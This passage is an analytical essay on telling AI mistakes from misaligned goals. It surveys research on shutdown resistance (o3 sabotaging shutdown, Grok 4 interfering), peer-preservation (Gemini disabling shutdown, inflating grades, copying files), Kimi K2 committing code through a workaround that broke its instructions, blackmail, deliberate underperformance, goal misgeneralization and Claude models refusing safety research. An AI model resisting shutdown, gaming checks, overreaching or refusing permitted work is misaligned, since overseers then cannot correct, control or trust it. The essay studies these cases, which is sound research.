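| 1 to 1 | 2% | 0.05% |

If the engineer took her odds of 99 to 1 from experience with human colleagues, she would be assuming that the agent resembles them in the relevant way. She would do better to base the odds on evidence from similar systems, including how often their alarming behavior has turned out to have a benign explanation, and to check how much her conclusion changes if those odds are wrong.

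The second update also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose the agent carried on the first time because a software fault deleted her message, and she sends the same message again by the same route. A mistaken agent would almost certainly carry on again, because it still hasn't received the information about the gauge. The probability of the second result under error is then close to 1 instead of 0.02, and the odds become 2.2 × 1/0.9, or about 2.4 to 1. Her credence in error should be about 71%, but multiplying by 0.02/0.9 again would give 5%. If she thought there was a 50% chance that whatever blocked the first message would also block the second, her credence should be 55%. Rewiring the gauge would be a better second test, because it doesn't rely on the agent reading anything.

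The figure of 0.02 only suits errors that correction can fix. A message can fix a false belief about a gauge, but telling an image classifier about pandas won't stop it from labeling one a gibbon. If the agent's errors were like the classifier's, a mistaken agent might have a 0.3 probability of carrying on after being corrected. One failed correction would then leave the probability of error at 97%. When an agent can make strange errors, error is more probable to begin with, and correction is a weaker test for it.

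The calculation also leaves out an agent that knows the cupboard is full but orders more clips anyway, because it has the ordinary goal of completing its daily ordering task and doesn't mind the waste. Suppose the engineer assigns a probability of 90% to error, 9% to this careless agent and 1% to the odd goal, and that the careless agent, like one with the odd goal, would ignore her correction with a probability of 0.9. After one failed correction, error falls to about 17%, while the careless agent rises to 75% and the odd goal to only 8%. The odd goal can't rise above 10% however often she repeats this kind of test, because the results are equally likely under either explanation and the careless agent started out nine times as probable. To tell the two apart, she would need a test in which they would behave differently, such as offering the agent a way to complete its task without ordering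 any clips.

### Charitable beliefs and charitable actions

Suppose the engineer has run no tests yet and gives the odd goal a credence of 1%. Suppose also that an agent with this goal would eventually cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever units the company uses, and that a safeguard costing 5 would reliably prevent it. The expected loss without the safeguard is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the safeguard is worth buying even though she is 99% sure that the agent is merely confused.

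The safeguard is worth using whenever the chance of an odd goal is above 0.5% (5/1,000). At a chance of 0.1%, the expected loss would be only 1, and the odd goal alone would not justify the safeguard. Prior odds therefore still matter, but for this decision she only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.5%. If the safeguard worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 1%, and she would be indifferent between the two choices.

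Charitable belief and charitable action are harder to separate among people than with AI systems. If Walter's daughter hid his saucer as a precaution, he would take it as an accusation, and she might regret it even if the precaution were easy to take. Institutions avoid this problem by checking everyone. For example, a shop manager can count every till at closing time without accusing any particular cashier of theft.

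Suspicion may also do harm when it is directed at AI systems. Marks and colleagues suggest that if an assistant believes it is mistreated, the network might portray it as resentful, which could lead the assistant to sabotage its developer's work. This is speculative, but it is a reason to prefer routine limits on what all agents can do to measures that treat one agent as malicious.

Routine limits also guard against ordinary mistakes. The engineer is 99% confident that the agent is confused, so if confusion would cause an avoidable loss of only 20, the expected loss from confusion is 19.8, almost twice that from the odd goal. She would then have good reason to buy the safeguard even if she were certain that the agent was only trying to keep the cupboard well stocked.

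## What random and consistent failures show about goals

The engineer could also rerun the same morning many times, with the same full cupboard, and count how often the office agent orders more clips. If it orders on some runs and waits on others, it probably has no steady desire to add clips to a full cupboard. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a large scale, giving AI models each task at least about 30 times. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't further any goal.

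### Splitting an error in two

Suppose the office needs 10 boxes of clips and the engineer runs the same order four times. The error on each run is the squared difference between the number ordered and 10. The average error over the runs splits exactly into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

The bias is the difference between the agent's average order and the correct one. The variance is the average squared difference between each order and the agent's own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

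Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

| Boxes ordered on four runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 12, 14, 12, 14 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions applies the same idea to the probability a model gives each option.

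For programming tasks, each run scores 1 on a test if the program passes it and 0 if it fails. If the agent passes a test on a share p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence on that test is p. Oddly, this means that an agent that fails one run in ten because it occasionally decides to sabotage the program has an error-incoherence of 90% on that test, while an agent that fails every run, each time through a different blunder, has an error-incoherence of zero.

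### Longer reasoning, harder questions, bigger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that newer ones have since surpassed. The tasks included questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, 500 software problems, and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

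On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question had substantially higher error-incoherence than the others, although they were about equally accurate. This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. However, the difference may partly reflect the questions rather than the models, because a short argument might lead to only one tempting wrong answer, while longer ones can lead to several.

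Model size had a less regular effect. The researchers sorted the general knowledge questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest in their study, reasoned about them. Bigger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Among the small networks, increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance, so the networks learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

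Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. This works well for exams, but an agent can't average actions such as sending a tip to the police.

In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about developers rewarding the wrong thing, since this could train a model to pursue a bad goal consistently.

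### What critics made of it

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%, but it would hardly ever fail, and the high figure would not be very reassuring if its goals were bad. He adds that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the small networks failed for lack of ability, so their failures are no evidence about misaligned goals in a superintelligent system.

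One of the researchers replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The team has since revised both the paper and the blog post. The finding about longer reasoning still holds despite these objections, but the forecast about accidents is much less secure.

Another critique, *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, argues that scattered failures have three causes: a model may lose track of something it read earlier, never look for information it needs, or understand the situation but weigh its values badly. The author predicts that the first cause is the most common in long tasks and proposes tests, but reports no results. If the third cause produces even some of the scatter, an interpreter can't treat every scattered failure as an error,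 because a model that weighs its values badly may still have all its facts right.

### What repeating a task can tell an interpreter

Inconsistent failures count against a stable, strange goal. In one example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked a safety question about being disconnected, and its choice between the two answers changed on almost every run. They picked this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical, but a fixed desire to stay switched on would be a poor explanation for those answers.

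However, random failures are equally strong evidence against a consistent false belief. If the office agent always read the gauge backwards, it would order clips every time the cupboard was full. An agent that orders them on only some of those runs is more likely to be making slips or reasoning differently from run to run.

Behavior that serves a steady goal can also look random to someone who measures the wrong thing. The clip agent had no preference between two factories with the same output, though choosing one of them would save a bystander's life. If it chose at random, the bystander would live in about half the runs. An investigator who scored the agent on lives would find an error-incoherence of about 50%, even though scoring it on clips would show no error. She would think of counting clips only if she already suspected that the agent wanted them.

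Consistent failure helps even less in choosing between error and an odd goal. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably just has a misconception about chemistry. If the office agent orders clips on all ten runs, a misread gauge and a desire for clips in full cupboards would each explain the result equally well. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the runs leave the engineer's prior odds about the same. To distinguish the two explanations, she needs to change the situation instead of repeating it.

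### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) made changes of this kind with a much simpler agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it appears to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

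The agent may have had the odd goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level. Or it may have wanted the coin, as its trainers intended, and falsely believed the coin was at the end. Langosco and colleagues also say that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which would be a different error. All three explanations predict that it will run past the coin in level after level.

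One way to separate them is to watch what the agent does when it reaches the end and finds no coin. Someone who had gone there for the coin would look around and go back for it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent, which jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Over 50,000 levels it got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a policy of always moving right. The researchers think the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

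They also produced an agent that did pursue the coin. Their algorithm examined unrewarded levels and proposed two candidate goals, a person picked the right one, and further training on that goal raised the success rate to 71.70%. Where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, this agent went back for the coin. This shows that turning back was possible and that an agent seeking the coin would do it. It is strong evidence against the explanation that the standard agent recognized the coin but had its location wrong, but not against the explanation that it failed to recognize the coin.

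Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall passable. An agent that expected to find the coin beside the wall should have stopped there, but theirs ran on through the wall all 114 times it got that far. An interpreter could still say the agent wanted the coin and believed the coin was always further to the right. But if neither seeing the coin nor reaching the wall can change this belief, it has the same effects on the agent's behavior as a desire to go right, and there is little reason to call it a belief about coins.

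The agent did contain something like a false belief. Training had produced an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was coming. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Since the critic's job is to predict reward, this looks like a mistaken expectation that reward comes at the wall. But that expectation doesn't explain what the agent did, because the actor ran straight through the place the critic rated highest.

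A tendency to go right therefore explains the trials better than a mistaken search for the coin does, but the trials don't establish that going right was a final goal.

### Whether so simple an agent has goals or beliefs

The coin agent was a feedforward network with no memory between moves, so it could not remember that it had just checked the end of the level. We could say that it wanted to go right, or that it had a habit of moving right and was good at jumping over things.

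Langosco and colleagues proposed a test for this, which compares how probable an agent's path is if it was pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent was a "device" following a fixed policy. They tried the calculation on a simple grid, not on the coin agent. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the goal's former location came from an agent with a goal. For the path of a policy that broke down when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.0674. The calculation is impractical for large environments. It also considers only goals of reaching a particular square and makes no allowance for false beliefs, so an agent looking for its reward in the wrong square would be classified as having the goal of reaching that square.

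*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem with a weaker definition. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the model represents the goal or has a "desire" to pursue it. In one example, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing points. If the agent had followed the bot because it believed the bot was an expert, losing points should have weakened that belief. But the bot it followed in training had been reliable, so the agent may never have learned that losing points was a reason to stop following.

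In other cases there may be no fact about which description is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding runs where it got stuck or had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. We could say it wanted yellow things, or that it wanted the line and mistook the gem for it. Its training had never separated the two, and the agent may have been too simple for there to be a difference.

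The choice between these descriptions matters less to engineers who can retrain such an agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why such levels matter, using the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is away from its usual corner in only 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training that stops within 1% of the best possible score may not correct the habit.

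Their remedy is to keep training the mouse on the mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that an idealized version of this training prevents the failure, provided the trainers can produce mazes that reveal it and reward the right behavior in them. In their experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than standard training but still sometimes failed. The method would work equally well on a mouse that wanted to be in the corner and on one that wanted cheese and assumed it was there, since both do badly when the cheese is somewhere else. So we can't tell which kind of mouse it was from the fact that it learns to find the cheese. To find out, someone would have had to tell the original mouse where the cheese was and see whether it changed course, but neither the mouse nor the coin agent could be told anything.

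## Testing for a mistake by changing what the model is told

If engineers suspect that a language model acted strangely because it misunderstood something, they can put it back in the same situation, explain what they think it misunderstood, and see whether it acts differently. Researchers who do this kind of investigation have started to call it model forensics.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 essay, argues for such testing with a hypothetical case in which a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model mistakenly thought it was making a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But a model that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

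### Mistake and misalignment

The essay calls a bad action a mistake if the AI system caused harm without realizing it, and misalignment if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway. Both definitions concern what the system knew. Neither mentions its final goal, so the office agent could order unwanted clips in any of four ways:

| | Ordinary goal | Odd goal |
|---|---|---|
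| Mistake | It wants the office supplied and misreads the gauge | It wants clips in full cupboards and assumes the office does too |
| Misalignment | It wants to complete its daily order and knows the office has enough clips | It wants clips in full cupboards and knows the office doesn't |

A model can knowingly break a rule without having a strange goal. If investigators prove that it knew it was breaking the rule, they have ruled out one kind of error, but they still don't know what goal it was pursuing.

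To support even a limited conclusion, these tests have to show that the model had the relevant facts. In the simulated email tasks of *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a model can't take the harmful action without identifiers that appear only in the messages describing the conflict, so any model that takes it has opened those messages. But a model may read a fact without keeping it in mind. The model sometimes tried the harmful action early in a run, then changed course and refused.

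A model's knowledge may also be less unified than a person's. The forensics essay, drawing on Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, suggests that a model could hold a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another, or that one part of the network could drive an action while another part represents the action as wrong. In such cases, there may be no clear answer to whether the model knew. The essay therefore uses "motivation" to mean only a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across a variety of contexts.

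### Kimi K2 and the type errors

In *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to collect hypotheses about why it did what it did. Then they work out what each hypothesis predicts, change one feature of the situation, and compare how often the behavior occurs. They test the hypotheses instead of relying on the chain of thought alone, because a model's stated reasons are sometimes not what causes its behavior.

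One of their subjects was Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to set up a type checker for a software library and then commit a small file (save it to the project's official history). A type checker looks for places where a program uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number. The library already contained many type errors, and the new checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or commit the file using a workaround that violated its instructions. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

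The model's reasoning included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", so it may have been unwilling to do the work. Or it may have wrongly believed that it was supposed to leave the errors alone.

An unwilling model should use fewer workarounds when there is less work to avoid. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. If Kimi sincerely thought it should leave the errors alone, it should say so at least occasionally when someone describes the situation in the third person and asks what to do, but it never did.

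Neither result is conclusive. A model that doubted it *could* fix so many errors, or that tended to lose track during long jobs, would also do better with fewer errors to fix. And a model's opinion about someone else's conduct may differ from what it believed while acting. In a related experiment, Kimi read a file containing a secret number. It defended this 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when the question was in the third person. The researchers have no independent record of the model's real reasons, so they rely on several different experiments with consistent results. They conclude that Kimi is genuinely disposed to choose courses of action that take less effort.

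The best available explanation seems to be that Kimi was avoiding tedious work. A charitable interpreter usually compares error with strange goals, but neither fits here, because Kimi doesn't seem to have misunderstood the job and avoiding tedious work is a very ordinary goal.

It is harder to say whether Kimi knew that the user would object. The researchers reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how broad a review of its work would be. Kimi showed no tendency to pick the narrower review after using a workaround. But it might have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to use a workaround but not to hide it. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that Kimi knew, and thinks this test had only a 30% chance of exposing it if so. The clean result should lower her credence only to 0.7/1.7, or about 41%.

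### Changing one thing at a time

Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company based in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs, for example by adding a warning to the email. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero.

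They then tested which part of the material mattered. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several concerns together. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate once they had removed some of the stronger concerns. An investigator who tested only the change of country would have wrongly concluded that the country was irrelevant.

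The model also warned a company's board in 88% of runs but a regulator in only 23%. A reader of a few of its speeches about human rights might have expected the reverse. The researchers infer that the recipient's financial stake was one of the things that influenced its behavior.

An edit can also change more than the investigator intended, or remove only part of what she wanted gone. To run any of these tests, engineers must be able to recreate the situation, so they need the full record of messages and files, and may have to imitate outside websites that have since changed. If the record is long, they can save effort by resampling, which means rerunning the model from different points to find where it made the decision. Anthropic later used this method to study break-ins by its own models.

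### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns models that resist being turned off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, gave models a series of easy math problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

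A person who resisted shutdown as o3 did would probably want to stay alive. That goal isn't odd, since almost everyone has it, but nobody gave it to o3, and finding it there would be alarming. A more mundane explanation is that o3 was trying to finish its math problems. In those runs, Palisade hadn't told it to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems until there were none left and then submit all its answers together, so it would lose all its work if it was shut down early. When the shutdown notice came, it requested the next problem immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. In the others, it mostly tried to submit early, save its results or read the relevant scripts.

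The researchers next told the model at the start that it might get a shutdown notice and must comply. Immediate compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, the model's reasoning always mentioned a need to complete its main task or at least to avoid losing its progress.

They then told Gemini that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, and that it should comply by requesting the next problem as usual. They added the second point because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by doing nothing, which the scoring counted as non-compliance. With both clarifications, the model complied in all 1,000 runs.

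It still complied in all 1,000 runs when it was also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in 500 runs with the same instructions. When the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied without any special instructions. After zero failures in 1,000 runs, a true failure rate above about 0.3% would be surprising, though failure is still possible.

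### Why the percentages differ

Palisade's later results look much worse. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Thorstad goes through their figures prompt by prompt in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), and they are easier to compare side by side with the others:

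| Experiment | Model | Instruction about shutdown | What counts as resistance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, 2025 | o3 | None | Sabotage | 79% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Anything except immediate compliance | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comply if a notice comes | Same | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | Shutdown comes first, and how to comply | Same | 0% |
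| Schlatter and colleagues | o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 | None | Answering later problems | 88% to 95% |
| Schlatter and colleagues | Grok 4 | Allow shutdown | Same | 72% |
| Schlatter and colleagues | Grok 4 | Allow it even if the task is unfinished | Same | 67% |
| Schlatter and colleagues | Grok 4 | Allow it above any other instruction | Same | 2% |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as compliance. Google DeepMind scored a run as a failure if Gemini looked around briefly before complying, but Palisade didn't. In Palisade's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run once its instructions told it to allow shutdown, but its rate was only 84% on the stricter measure.

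The wording of the prompt also matters. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than Google DeepMind's prompts, which also explained how to comply. With the plain instruction to allow shutdown, GPT-5's resistance fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, so Grok 4 accounts for most of the remaining resistance in the table.

The 97% figure is higher than any in the table for a model told to comply. It probably comes from trials that put the instruction to comply in the system prompt, where developers write standing instructions, instead of in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt.

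Neither a desire to survive nor ambiguous instructions explains this effect well. A model that badly wanted to survive would have no reason to act differently depending on where in the prompt the instruction appeared. Ambiguity is also a weak explanation when a model is told not to interfere and still does so 97% of the time. Perhaps training, which rewards finishing tasks, has given some models a habit of finishing them that one sentence can't reliably override. Nobody has shown this, and such a habit would be hard to classify as a false belief.

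The results about being replaced could reflect a mild preference for staying on that showed only when the models' orders allowed it. Palisade found in 2025 that models resisted more when a warning said that they would never run again. Google DeepMind's similar warning had no effect, but its models also had clear orders to put shutdown first, and Google DeepMind accepts that its experiments leave that possibility open. Google DeepMind also meant the warning to raise the stakes, while Thorstad describes it as telling the models the reason for the shutdown, which might make them more willing to cooperate.

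### Compliance and instrumental reasoning

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance in this environment better than a survival drive does. A commenter on the post objected that this overlooks a third explanation. A model can work out that being shut down would keep it from finishing its task, or almost any other task. It may resist for that reason but still obey a direct order, because for now it gives explicit instructions more weight. If so, its obedience doesn't show that it never reasoned this way. The commenter added that developers can't write a separate order against every harmful thing that a smarter model might find useful.

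One of the researchers replied that this worry has two versions. In the narrow version, a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its particular task. In the general version, training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought the narrow version fully explained the results, which therefore gave no evidence for the general one.

The commenter thought the narrow version was bad enough, because a model that concluded anew in each session that it should stay on would behave much like one with a permanent goal of staying on. The researcher thought the difference was crucial. If a model gets its goals from its instructions, developers can also put limits in those instructions, for example that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else. This is harder to do with a goal that persists across sessions.

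Neither of them argued that the models want to survive for its own sake. They disagreed about whether a model with the ordinary goal of finishing its task was confused about its orders or was reasoning well about how to finish. Clarifying the orders can't settle this, because a confused model would comply afterwards, and so would an obedient model that had reasoned well. The experiment is good evidence only against a strong desire to survive, because such a desire should have made at least some of the models resist.

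Gemini's reasoning offers some support for the explanation that it was confused. In 33% of the runs where it did not comply immediately, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With the advance warning, there were fewer such failures, but the share rose to 89%. Another commenter was not convinced that the warning was ambiguous, and compared the model to a student who knows he must give up his pen if someone comes to take it, but hides it anyway. One of the researchers instead compared the situation to an escape room where you reach for the key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game. You may well assume that getting around the voice is the puzzle.

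The escape room is the better comparison if the model really thought that way before it acted. Knowing how often Gemini had the same suspicion in the runs where it complied would also help show whether the suspicion made a difference. Gemini was right that it was in an artificial test, so any error it made was about what the testers wanted.

An agent can resist shutdown without making any error. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that has an off switch and prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the switch. One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the switch in itself and cares only about the consequences.

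Thorstad thinks this leaves out a familiar possibility, that a preference can depend on what one has been asked to do. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, a model that wants to finish its math problems unless someone tells it to stop would behave as Gemini did under clear orders.

He also gives four reasons why Palisade's results don't show that a future AI would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm. It was one task in one study. Most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by making the instructions clearer. The point about Grok 4 somewhat understates how widespread the problem was, since moving the instruction to the system prompt made models in general less obedient. But he is surely right that a model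 that won't abandon a math test might behave differently if carrying on would kill people.

The dispute over o3 has lasted longer than the one over Kimi partly because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders read o3's full reasoning. Google DeepMind developed its explanation by reading Gemini's reasoning and then found that the same instructions worked on o3, but o3 could have complied for other reasons. Kimi's investigators could also vary the number of type errors, and their hypotheses implied different results when they did. Investigators would need a similar test for o3. One commenter proposed giving a model a goal through extra training rather than instructions, then checking whether it resists shutdown when nobody has asked it to finish anything.

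### Protecting another model

A study reported in April 2026 seemed to provide a case in which no assigned goal could explain the models' behavior. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes how researchers at two University of California campuses placed seven models in a fictional company. Each model was given a job, such as grading another model's work, that would get the other model shut down if done honestly. Nobody asked the models to prevent the shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Others inflated grades or copied the other model's files to safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 protested openly, refusing the task and calling it unethical.

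*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the published paper, covers eight models and concludes that they can pursue "unassigned goals" that override the user's. Its co-author Yujin Potter was more guarded, writing that the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and doesn't claim "an intrinsic motive", according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). Readers who thought it did claim a motive made an understandable mistake, since the paper describes the models as pursuing goals. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models did it. The possibilities the team lists include role-playing, imitation of human text, an idea of harm that safety training had made too broad, and a genuine motive.

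If the models do want to protect their colleagues, they share a common human goal, which isn't odd in the sense of being pointless. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect it from systems trained on human data. But the goal would be misplaced in these models, and it would be a serious problem for any company that uses one model to check another.

Kahn contrasts the study with research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, which found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless their prompts stressed the importance of their goal. Song said that her prompts contained no such language. The supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, complicates this a little, because it shows that the standard prompt, carried over from the earlier work, told each model to develop a coherent plan, to keep working until it had nothing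 left to do, and that it didn't need permission to complete its task. The researchers added these instructions to improve the models' use of tools, but they call the language "agency-eliciting" and left it out of one of their new experiments. It is not obvious that the instructions would lead a model to favor the other one, since completing the task meant letting the shutdown happen.

Another of their experiments tests a more charitable explanation: a model that copies a colleague's files to another server may think that the files are valuable and that the company is about to delete them by accident. The researchers added a notice that everything on the server was scheduled for permanent deletion and that the company no longer needed it. They also replaced the colleague's files with a large, recent database of customer transactions, under the same notice. A model that was just being careful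 with company property should rescue the database at least as often as the colleague's files. If it rescues the colleague's files much more often, trying to prevent an accidental deletion is no longer a good explanation of its behavior.

According to the full title of the follow-up, models resist "in defiance of user instructions", so it is less likely that they simply didn't know the instructions. They could still be either trying to protect each other or acting out a story about loyal robots. A comparison with files belonging to a fictional character in the same story might help show which.

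### Ten cases with benign explanations

The forensics essay lists ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out, on investigation, to have a benign explanation:

| What the model did | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after reading false, damaging claims about its maker | It took the claims for planted text meant to hijack it |
| Claude models refused to help with certain safety research | They may have taken the requests for attempts to trick them |
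| Claude Mythos Preview used methods its users wouldn't endorse | Its zeal to finish the task outweighed the risks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were going to delete it | The rate fell from 86% to 18% without a line urging it to consider its ability to pursue its goals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions in tests | It often saw the tests as puzzles or harmless simulations |
| Models disabled a shutdown mechanism during math problems | They were unsure which instruction came first |
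| Gemini models took the very action that a test was checking for | They recognized the test and deliberately played along |
| Gemini 3 Pro used tools it had orders not to use | Its permitted tool was broken, and clearer instructions solved the problem |
| Kimi K2 Thinking copied practice answers into its solution | It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so |
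| DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a math test | It read a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to do badly |

"Benign" covers a good deal here. Only the cases of the planted text, the refused research and the math test clearly involve a false belief about what was going on. The Gemini models that played along were right that they were in a test. Mythos Preview may have known perfectly well that users would object, in which case its behavior meets the essay's own definition of misalignment. And the blackmail figure identifies a sentence that encouraged the behavior without explaining the 18% that remained. (Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.)

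None of the ten investigations, however, found an odd final goal. The engineer needed this kind of evidence for her prior odds. How much it should change them depends on how the cases got onto the list.

Ten cases would be a small sample even if someone had drawn them at random from all alarming incidents. If 26% of such incidents had a sinister explanation, all ten would be benign about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the list alone couldn't justify her odds of 99 to 1.

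But the cases are not a random sample. The essay presents them to persuade readers that bad behavior often has a benign cause, so a case with a sinister cause would not have been a candidate. An essayist who knew of ten benign cases and five sinister ones could have published the same list. The essay also says that investigations in the literature have largely found benign explanations. That is better evidence, but published investigations are also a selection. Researchers are more likely to write up a puzzle they solved, and an instruction that makes the behavior vanish is an unusually satisfying solution.

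A misaligned model might also contribute few cases to this list. According to the essay, a capable one would act mainly where it had an innocent excuse, and investigators would sometimes accept the excuse. News coverage can create the opposite bias, since newspapers favor stories about scheming AI and may never hear about ordinary mistakes. But that affects which incidents people worry about more than which ones are listed here.

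Unlike the ten cases, at least one later investigation by Anthropic found misalignment and biased reasoning behind break-ins by its models. The ten cases are therefore best used as a list of innocent explanations to check before accusing a model. To measure how often such explanations are correct, a company would need to decide in advance which incidents to investigate and then report all of them, including the ones it couldn't explain.

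### Two models that do the same thing

Investigators can't use the Kimi and o3 cases to check how often their methods give the right answer, because nobody knows the truth about those cases. The forensics essay proposes a trial in which the researchers know the answer. They prepare two models that take the same bad action, one for misaligned reasons and the other by mistake. An investigator writes a report on each model, and a third party, perhaps another language model, judges from the reports which one had misaligned reasons.

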